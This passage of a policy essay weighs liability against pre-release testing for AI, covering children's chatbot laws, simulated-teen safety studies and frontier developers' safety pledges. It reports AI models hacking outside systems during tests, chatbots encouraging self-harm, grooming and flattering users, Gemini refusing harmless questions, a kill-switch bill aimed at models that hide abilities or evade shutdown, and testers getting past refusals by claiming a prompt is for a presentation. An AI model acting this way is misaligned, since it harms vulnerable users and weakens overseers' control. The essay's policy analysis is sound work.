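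Catastrophes fit Shavell's case for regulation much better, mainly because no company could pay for the damage. If a court valued each death at $13 million, roughly the figure US transport officials use, an attack that killed a million people would do $13 trillion of damage. Suppose a week of testing, costing $20 million, lowered the chance of such an attack by 1 in 100,000. It would prevent $130 million of expected harm, so under the Hand formula the developer should run the test. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so the test would reduce its expected liability by only $5 million, and a company that considered only its legal risk would skip it. Compulsory insurance could help, but no insurer could cover $13 trillion either.

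The developer might also avoid liability. Investigators would have to trace the attack to a particular model, which could be impossible if the attacker had downloaded the weights and kept no records. The developer would then argue, as OpenAI does in the Florida case, that it couldn't foresee someone else's crime.

Shavell's point about knowledge applies less clearly to catastrophes. The developer knows the model better, but the government knows more about weapons and the people trying to build them, and can compare models from several companies. Neither can estimate the probability of an attack with much confidence. Because liability fails here, the threat of lawsuits is a poor reason to do without regulation before release. But such regulation won't necessarily do better, since a regulator with poor tests may block the wrong models.

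### Whether a passed test should be a defence

Shavell thought the best policy would often combine liability with regulation. If a law required a test before release, someone would have to decide what happens when a model passes and later hurts people.

Under ordinary American law, complying with a safety rule is evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it, because courts usually treat such rules as minimums. In many states, however, a company that violates a safety statute is automatically negligent, or presumed to be, if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The injured person must still prove that the violation caused the harm. A legal testing requirement would therefore make it easier to sue a developer that skipped the test.

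Developers have reasonable arguments for a stronger defence. A company that has done everything the government asked may think it unfair for a jury to demand more with hindsight. Legal protection could also persuade companies to accept audits they would otherwise avoid. California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have given developers certified by a private body a defence against some injury claims.

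A complete defence would discourage precautions beyond the required test. In the earlier example, suppose the law required only the first extra week of testing. A developer that passed would have no legal reason to do the second week, even though it would cost $20 million and prevent $25 million of expected harm. The developer would also have less reason to monitor the system after release, when a company often learns the most.

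American law on medical products suggests a compromise. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full federal approval of a heart catheter blocked state-law claims about its design. But in 1996 it had allowed similar claims over a pacemaker that had gone through a lighter review, which took officials an average of about 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a full review. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court also allowed a claim over a drug's federally approved warning label, partly because the manufacturer remained responsible for updating it as new risks emerged.

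Few AI models have had close to 1,200 hours of outside review. Reviewers spent four person-months, or about 640 hours, on Google DeepMind's safety case, and they examined only one kind of risk. Given such limited review, passing a safety test should carry some weight in court but not give the developer immunity. Congress could reasonably tell courts to presume that a developer whose model passed took due care, unless an injured person proves otherwise. The presumption should cover only the tested version and the risks that the test covered, so passing a test for biological weapons risk would not protect a developer in a case like Raine's. A developer that hid a bad result from the evaluator should lose the presumption altogether.

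Congress could also shield developers from injury claims without meaning to. The Senate draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, and negligence and product liability are mostly state law. Unless a bill expressly preserved injury claims, a developer could argue that the bill had abolished them, even for a model that no federal official had tested.

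## Stricter duties toward children

A company that can expect children to use its product usually owes more care than one that deals only with adults. In *Sioux City & Pacific Railroad v. Stout* (1873), the US Supreme Court upheld damages for a six-year-old who injured his foot while playing on an unlocked railway turntable. The boy was trespassing, and an adult trespasser would probably have received nothing. But the railroad had reason to expect children would play there, and it could easily have locked the turntable.

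Children judge danger less well than adults, so warnings protect them less. They also misuse products in ways that makers can predict, such as trying to open medicine bottles. An adult can accept a risk in return for a benefit, but a child's consent generally doesn't count in law, so someone else has to decide beforehand whether the risk is acceptable.

American product law sometimes makes safety testing a condition of sale. Since 2008, products designed mainly for children aged 12 or under have needed testing by an outside laboratory, while most products for adults have not. Child-resistant packaging must also be tested on children, most of them about four years old. At least 80% of the children must fail to open the package, even after an adult has shown them how. At least 90% of the older adults tested must be able to open it, so a company can't pass by making a package that nobody can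 open.

The law can therefore make safety testing a condition of release for children's products without doing so for products in general. Such a condition would be easier to justify for children's chatbots than for all frontier models. The harms are common enough to measure, and a false block costs less because a company can hold back the version for minors and still sell to adults. Suppose that one chatbot in five is dangerous to children and that each dangerous one would do $200 million of harm. Suppose also that tests cost $5 million per chatbot, catch 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly block 10% of the safe ones, at $50 million per false block. The condition would then prevent $32 million of expected harm per chatbot at an expected cost of $9 million. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion would hold under fairly large changes to them.

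It is hard to define which products the stricter duties should cover. ChatGPT isn't designed mainly for children, so a rule like the one for toys would not cover it. A rule for products that children are likely to use would cover nearly every popular chatbot. That broader rule would work as a separate condition only if companies could tell which users are children, or gave everyone the children's version.

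### What the rules require, and when

State legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The main American, British and Australian rules and proposals differ mostly in what a company must have in place and when.

| Rule | Status | What the company needs | When it needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
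| SB 243 (California) | In force since January 2026 | A protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm | As long as the chatbot is available |
| AB 1064 (California) | Vetoed in October 2025 | A chatbot not foreseeably capable of certain harms | Before minors can use it |
| Adam's Law (California) | Signed; main duties start in July 2027 | A risk assessment and reasonable mitigation, and later an outside audit | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot |
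| S 9051 (New York) | Signed; starts in January 2027 | An age check | Before a user gets any "unsafe" feature |
| GUARD Act (US Senate bill) | Introduced in October 2025, not enacted | Age verification, and no AI companions for minors | Before anyone can chat |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Children's duties in force since July 2025 | A children's risk assessment and protective measures | Before a significant change, but after launch for a new service |
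| Industry codes (Australia) | In force for chatbots since March 2026 | An age check, if the chatbot is likely to produce sexual or self-harm material | Before a user can reach that material |

Every rule here forbids something until a safeguard or an assessment exists, but none sets a score that a chatbot must reach.

The simplest of these laws, California's SB 243, bars a company from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The law defines a companion chatbot as any system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. But the condition is only that a protocol exists, so a company with a bad one can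 still offer its chatbot.

AB 1064 would have gone much further by prohibiting giving minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit conversation, according to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In a message reproduced by the California Legislature, he called the interactions "abhorrent" but objected to preventing young people from using these tools altogether. It was reasonable to read the bill as having that effect, because a persistent user can get almost any current model to do something on that list.

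OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure. They dropped it after other child-safety groups objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature. Legislators built on the measure to write SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed the bill, with OpenAI's support, on 10 September 2026.

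### Adam's Law as a release condition

Adam's Law contains a real release condition. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must assess the risk of physical, financial, severe psychological, privacy and discrimination harms to children, and take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it finds, "before making a new or substantially modified companion chatbot available". The assessment must include a summary of any test results, and a company that relies only on public benchmarks must justify this. A modification counts as substantial if it materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it. This definition is better than the FRONTIER Act's because it would cover a change in the model itself.

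The company judges its own assessment. An earlier version of the bill also required companies to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of these harms to a minor, much like the prohibition in SB 1047, but the legislature removed that requirement. A company that has taken reasonable measures can therefore release a chatbot even if a serious risk remains.

Companies must get a first outside audit by 1 January 2029, and a chatbot that launches after that date needs one before it opens to the public. Audits then follow every two years. A modified chatbot needs a new audit before release if the company's own assessment shows an increased risk to children, which gives the company an incentive not to find increased risk. The auditor reports on whether the company has complied, but the law doesn't forbid release after a bad report. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly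 revenue are exempt until 2032, perhaps in response to complaints about the cost to startups.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company negligently skipped the risk assessment for a chatbot with 100,000 child users in California, and a court counted all of them as affected, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. Parents can sue under the act over a missing safeguard that harmed their child, but not over a missing risk assessment. They could still use the missing assessment as evidence in an ordinary negligence case, because the act leaves other legal duties in place.

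The timetable of Adam's Law seems to contain a mistake. The act deletes SB 243's special protections for known minors, including break reminders and measures against sexual content. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties that replace those protections begin on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). As written, California appears to have weaker rules for minors during those six months than in 2026, though the suicide protocol stays in force.

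### New York, Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

New York's law, signed on 28 October 2026, regulates chatbot features. It lists a dozen kinds of "unsafe" behavior, including claims to be a real person with emotions, flattery, sexual material and encouragement of secrecy, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The list also covers simulating a personal relationship and using personal details from an earlier session, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Companies can offer these features only to users whom a permitted age check has identified as adults. The attorney general can seek damages, the shutdown of a chatbot and the destruction of data.

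This approach doesn't depend on a company's honest assessment of its own product, and a tester can look for each banned behavior directly. But Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot that remembers that a student had trouble with fractions last week is using a personal detail, but a decent tutor would do the same.

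Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and would ban AI companions for minors, whatever the products' test results. Other senators have proposed regulating the products instead. The SAFE KIDS Act from John Curtis and Adam Schiff would set federal rules on safety, privacy and parental tools, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported that a bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children.

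The House and Senate have moved separately on children's online safety. In late June 2026 the House passed a package by a wide margin, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four measures of its own, some of them on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

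In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children from companion chatbots, both before and after release. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which doesn't allow it to block a product's release. It can later sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that had told the commission it did no testing would find it harder to defend itself.

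### Britain and Australia

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 uses the broad trigger, applying its children's duties to covered services that children are likely to use, regardless of the company's intended audience. A provider must assess the risks to children of different ages, and must do so again before making any significant change to the service's design or operation. But a new service gets several months after launch to complete its first assessment, so a startup can release a whole chatbot before assessing its risks to children.

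The act also covers only some chatbots. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the act applies where users can share chatbots or their output with each other, where a chatbot searches several websites, and where a service produces pornography. A chatbot that only talks to one person may fall outside the act, although the worst cases have involved such conversations. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties are narrower than its duties to protect children, because much of the content that harms children is legal.

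Ofcom has begun to enforce the age-check rules against AI services. In November 2025 it imposed a £50,000 fine on the operator of a site that makes fake nude images, and in early 2026 it began investigating Novi, a companion chatbot company.

Australia's codes explicitly cover companion chatbots. The industry drafted them, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered them in September 2025, making them enforceable with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A company can release a risky chatbot in Australia without official approval, but it must check ages before giving people access to sexual or self-harm material. In October 2025, the commissioner sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Character Technologies, requiring them to explain how they protect children.

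### Tests with simulated teenagers

To test whether chatbots are safe for children, researchers mostly pose as children or write scripts for imaginary ones, because it would be unethical to give a distressed 14-year-old a chatbot that might encourage suicide. Laboratories can test child-resistant packaging with real children because the bottles are empty.

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), the psychiatrist Andrew Clark presented ten therapy and companion chatbots with three fictional teenagers, each of whom asked them to support two bad ideas, such as avoiding all human contact for a month or starting a relationship with an older teacher. The chatbots endorsed the idea in 19 of 60 cases, or 32%. Four endorsed at least half of the ideas put to them, and none opposed all six. Sixty answers are too few to rank ten products, but enough to show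 that the problem isn't rare.

For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When the chatbot refused, they could often get an answer by claiming it was for a presentation or a friend. They then sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. Because the group chose the prompts and tested the underlying model without going through the app, the 53% isn't an estimate of how often a 13-year-old using the app would get a harmful reply.

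Some tests use longer conversations. For *Darling Please Come Back Soon* (2025), two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults use accounts registered to children to talk to 50 characters on Character.AI for 50 hours. The groups recorded 669 harmful interactions, about 13 an hour, and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. They chose the characters and classified the interactions themselves, so an independent tester might count fewer, but even a tenth as many would be more than one an hour. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats, though no law required it to.

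Chatbots can also harm users by agreeing with them too much. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a Stanford study in which AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to repair a quarrel, and such chatbots also gained users' trust. A company that tested only for user satisfaction would probably miss this harm, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

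Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky each question would be to answer. None of the three chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions, but they didn't reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. Gemini often declined even harmless questions about statistics. The researchers didn't pose as minors, though teenagers ask similar questions.

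### Long conversations

Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with teen accounts in 2025. The chatbots generally responded well to short, explicit statements about self-harm. They did much worse in longer conversations, where they missed hints scattered over many messages. OpenAI has also admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

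Long sessions would be a problem even if the safeguards never weakened. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, independently of what came before, the chance of at least one in a session of 60 replies is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. The same chatbot would score 99% for safety on a test that grades each reply separately.

Adam's Law deals with this partly by making conversations shorter. By default, a child can use a chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't remember earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The limits should help with dependence, but they are a poor substitute for a safe chatbot. At the rate the two advocacy groups recorded on Character.AI, a child would have about 13 harmful interactions in the first hour. The daily limit also covers only one company's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches it can switch to another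 company's.

A company preparing a risk assessment under the law would do better to simulate whole sessions, including several days of sessions for older teenagers whose parents have turned on memory. The law doesn't require this, but it does require a description of the methods, so an auditor can at least see if a company tested only single questions.

### Age checks and privacy

Most of these rules require a way to tell children from adults. In California, phones and computers will ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account and pass an age bracket to each app, so the app doesn't need to see a document. For people who use a web browser, Eichen and Leong expect companies to follow rules that the state's attorney general has proposed for social media. Under those rules, a box that users tick to say "I am over 18" wouldn't be enough, but companies could estimate age from a photograph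 of the face, check government identification, or use cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor.

Critics object that everyone has to go through the age check, including adults who never wanted anything a child shouldn't see. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* makes this point against an earlier draft of the New York law. The burden depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose a chatbot has 9 million adult users and 1 million minors, and a check that estimates age from users' faces misclassifies 5% of each group. The check would let through 50,000 minors and require 450,000 adults to prove their age another way, probably with an identity document. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, so a leak that tied those conversations to a passport would be worse than most leaks.

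Legislators have reduced this risk but not removed it. New York requires companies to offer at least one way to check age without government identification and to delete age data after the check, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California lets a company skip age checks if it gives everyone the children's protections. An adult who wants to stay anonymous would then have to accept the one-hour limit, which is annoying but not dangerous.

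Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms to age verification, content restrictions and bans. Parental controls work well for families that use them, but the children at greatest risk may be those whose parents don't know the app exists. Only a default setting helps those children.

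### Lawful speech and lost help

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites, even though the checks burden adults. That decision concerned sexual material that states can lawfully keep from minors, and most chatbot output is not such material. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because minors have free-speech rights too. A law that requires an age check before any conversation, as the GUARD Act would, is therefore harder to defend than one that requires it only for sexual role-play. New York's ban on flattery falls between the two, and a court would have to decide whether it regulates a product's design or the opinions in its output.

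Restrictions can also take help away from isolated teenagers. In a Stanford study described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. If the same were true of teenagers, that would be 3,000 in every 100,000 users, far too many to ignore. But the participants were adults, and their reports can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot. The reports also can't show whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because a survey can't include users who died.

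The objection is strong against a ban but weaker against a release condition, since a chatbot that passes testing stays available. Its strength also depends on the law's details. Adam's Law expressly lets a chatbot give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying. When a child seems about to attempt suicide, the company must either notify a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line. It needn't notify the parent if that would put the child in serious danger, which matters for a teenager whose problem is the parent. But the law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, and a cautious company might respond by making its chatbot cold to a lonely 15-year-old.

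A child's age also matters. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued that New York should protect only children under 13, since a 16-year-old doing research for school needs far more than a 7-year-old playing games. Their needs do differ, but that cutoff is wrong for this problem because it would exclude Sewell Setzer, who was 14, and Adam Raine, who was 16. Graduated rules would fit better. In a small example from California, a chatbot can store old conversations for a 16-year-old to continue, provided it doesn't use them to build a lasting profile.

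Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation has a different objection to another federal bill, the CHATBOT Act. He thinks it would force one model of parenting on every family. Bans that no parent can lift have that problem, but defaults that parents can change, like California's time limits, largely avoid it.

### Testing the chatbot or the model

California and New York put their duties on the company that offers the chatbot, which may have bought the model from someone else. This is mostly the right approach to harm to children, because a chatbot's character, memory, age checks, session length and crisis response are all part of the product. The same model can run both a homework helper and an app that plays a jealous girlfriend, so a parent would learn little about either from a test of the model alone.

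But some faults come with the model, and the company that sells the app may be unable to find or fix them. A startup with ten employees can't retrain a model that flatters people, and it may not know when the model has changed. If the supplier updates the model and the chatbot starts to behave differently, that could count as a substantial modification under Adam's Law, and the startup would have to do a new risk assessment for the supplier's change.

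A sensible division would have the model's developer test for general tendencies, such as flattery and poor handling of self-harm, give the results to its customers and warn them before an update. The company that runs the app would then test the finished chatbot in long conversations with simulated children. Adam's Law allows a single assessment for a group of comparable chatbots. An app with thousands of user-made characters will need this option, but a company could interpret "comparable" too broadly and assess a math tutor and a vampire character together.

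Technology companies have also lobbied for wording in state rules that would exempt some of their main products, McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*. California's law leaves out customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. A narrow exemption for a bot that tracks parcels is harmless, but one for general-purpose assistants would have exempted ChatGPT, the chatbot in the case that gave the law its name.

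### Federal preemption

State child-safety laws are more likely than other state AI laws to survive federal preemption. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but his executive order of December 2025, which called for a single federal framework, told officials not to propose overriding state child-safety laws. The FRONTIER Act would also leave states free to protect minors. Companies have little to gain from asking Congress to override a law named after a teenager who died, and both parties want to be seen protecting children.

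The FRONTIER Act would probably not displace Adam's Law even without that exemption. The bill displaces state requirements for outside assessment of catastrophic risk, whereas California's auditors will check whether a chatbot protects children from self-harm, sexual material and manipulation. A federal law on children's chatbots would be a bigger threat to Adam's Law, since it could replace state rules on the same subject with weaker ones.

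The exemption also gives states a reason to present broader rules as child protection. A legislature could require outside testing of every general-purpose model that minors can use, which is nearly all of them, and include tests of whether a model gives help with weapons. A court would then have to decide whether testing a model for bioweapons assistance is a child-safety measure.

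## The case for a binding condition

California will soon require companies to assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it to children. The argument for a condition on all frontier models is more ambitious, because it would make release depend on what the tests find. It has five premises:

1. Releasing some frontier models could cause grave harm.
2. Nobody could undo some of that harm or compensate the victims.
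3. Competing developers won't hold back enough by choice.
4. Tests before release can catch enough of the danger.
5. The law can act on the results at a tolerable cost.

Each premise is a matter of degree, so a strong one can partly make up for a weak one. A test that catches a third of dangerous models may be well worth having if a release could kill millions of people, but it may not be if the worst likely result is a long computer outage.

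### Grave harm

Much of the recent evidence comes from accidents that AI companies reported themselves. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its count of break-ins by Claude models during tests to four, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Such hacks targeted government websites as well as companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

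Late in the year the National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports that a group of technology companies then urged organisations everywhere to adopt stronger encryption quickly. The agency's warning is more persuasive than a developer's because the agency has no AI model to sell. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weaker evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to avoid lawsuits.

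Sceptics can point out that these break-ins happened during testing, before any release, and that none came close to a catastrophe. But the premise doesn't depend on AI taking over the world, an idea President Trump has called a "HOAX" in a post cited by Solender. A criminal who wants to shut down a hospital needs only a model that hacks well and follows instructions, and a release could make one available.

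The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If companies had released 60 frontier models without a catastrophe, the share of such models that would cause one could still be as high as 1 in 20, by the 3/n bound. In the earlier invented example, a release condition paid for itself if 1 model in 170 was dangerous, which is well below that limit. The older models in that record were also less capable than the ones a new law would cover.

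### Harm that nobody can undo

A company that hosts its own model can shut it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in about a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want to require companies to have this ability. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a company to shut down or slow a model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and penalties could reach $20 million a day.

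The secretary could act if a model hid its abilities or tried to evade shutdown, or if its conduct killed at least ten people or did $100 million in damage. Acting on either of the first two signs might prevent a disaster, but an order that came only after ten deaths could only prevent further ones.

Regulators can't recall open weights by ordering a shutdown. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests. Sam Altman said that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI retrained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, judged that even this version stayed below the level OpenAI calls High, and released the model in August. A condition on open releases would need to require this kind of test, since attackers can also retrain a model they download.

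An invented example shows roughly how much the off switch reduces harm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous and, if it is, will do $1 billion of harm a week. If it runs on a hosted service, the developer notices after two weeks and turns it off, so the expected harm is $20 million. If it is released as a download, it keeps doing harm for a year until defences can stop it, so the expected harm is $520 million. A test that catches half of all dangerous models would prevent $10 million of expected harm from the hosted version and $260 million from the download. If testing, delay and mistaken blocks cost $50 million in total, the law should require the test before release for the download but not for the hosted service.

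Hosted services can still cause irreversible harm. Someone who learns in one conversation how to make a pathogen still knows how after the service closes. Stelling and colleagues add that industries like aviation became safer partly by learning from accidents, which isn't possible if the first accident is global or permanent. No company could pay for a million deaths, as noted in the earlier comparison with liability.

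Delay can also do permanent harm, since a patient may die while a regulator holds back a useful medical model. But a regulator who realises the mistake can end the delay the next day and limit further losses, while a developer who realises that it has published dangerous weights can't recall them. An American law would prevent only some of the harm from such releases, because it couldn't stop a foreign company from publishing similar weights.

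### Promises from 2023 to 2026

Competition can prevent companies from being as careful as they would like. Suppose two rivals are each considering another month of testing, which would save each $100 million in accidents and lawsuits. If both wait, each loses $50 million in delayed sales. If only one waits, it loses $500 million as customers go to the other. Both would be better off if both waited, but neither would wait alone, and each would be tempted to break an informal promise to wait. A law could require both to wait. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule while releasing models faster than the rule would allow.

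The companies' promises have become more detailed over time. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test products internally and externally before release. Eight more joined in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). O'Brien and Miller noted in July that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

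At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. On paper this was a release condition, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had met them. xAI published only a draft by the deadline. It then missed its own May target for the final version, which came out in August.

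Several safety reports also came late or not at all in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but published its first, brief model card about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

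For those three weeks, people outside Google were already using Gemini with no good way to find out whether the company had tested it thoroughly. Google may have done so and just been slow to publish the report.

Some companies have also made their promises depend on what rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must announce it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its flat promise to stop training a model if it couldn't ensure adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while less careful competitors carried on. That may well be true, and it's one of the best arguments for a rule that binds every developer.

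Outside assessors have rated the frameworks poorly. Stelling and colleagues gave the lowest overall score, 8%, to the Canadian company Cohere. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. No company got above a C+ in either 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies' wider safety practices. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but a panel of outside experts assigns the grades.

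The most damaging allegation against OpenAI is that its executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The New York Times reported this in September 2026, according to Basu. A better framework wouldn't have helped much if executives ignored the people applying it.

### The White House accord

After those hacking incidents, Trump and six executives signed a joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The executives were the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft did not sign.

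The accord has four layers:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that the models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
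- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

This is an improvement on 2023 because it requires an outside auditor and makes particular people at the top of each company responsible for the results. But the auditor only assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If a company chose a weak filter and the filter worked as designed, an auditor could truthfully give it a good report. None of the four layers makes a release depend on the auditor's findings.

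Companies that break the accord face no penalty. Mascellino reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. He was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but didn't say who would be on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

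The accord might have some indirect legal force. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators the next day that the ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could be used against AI companies, Roll Call reported. A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring its auditor might be deceiving customers, though one that openly withdrew from the accord probably wouldn't be.

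### Companies that held back

AI companies have also shown restraint that cost them money. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it didn't want to speed up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became by far the best-known company in the field. In 2026, Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and OpenAI delayed Astra.

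Altman also said in September that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This is weaker evidence of sacrifice, since the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, Basu notes. The delay also applied to a share sale rather than a model release.

Opponents of regulation are right that companies sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, but one company's restraint doesn't bind the others. The public got a powerful chatbot in 2022 despite Anthropic's caution, and GPT-5.5 went on sale soon after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

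An agreement among all the leading developers could in principle fix this without a law. Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws, proposed one in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Senator Wiener's office. Their pact would be independently verified and would slow frontier development until safety research caught up. Verification would make cheating harder, and companies might agree to such a pact sooner than Congress could pass a bill. But a company could leave when waiting became expensive, and a new competitor wouldn't have to join.

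### Whether tests and law are good enough

Current tests miss a great deal, as the earlier evidence on GPT-4o and Mythos Preview shows, but they have also led companies to repair or withhold models. A failed test is better evidence that a model is dangerous than a passed test is that it is safe. A cautious law could therefore block a release only after a clear failure, such as when a model writes working attacks and testers easily defeat its safeguards. It would not require proof that other models are safe.

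Suppose such a rule caught only 20% of dangerous models but blocked just 1% of safe ones. In the earlier example, where a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the rule would prevent $400 million of expected harm per model at an expected cost of about $120 million. The net benefit is smaller than the stricter condition's, but far fewer developers of safe models would have grounds to complain. If the chance of danger were 0.1%, the rule would prevent only $20 million of expected harm and wouldn't be worth its cost. A low probability of danger is therefore a bigger problem for the argument than weak tests.

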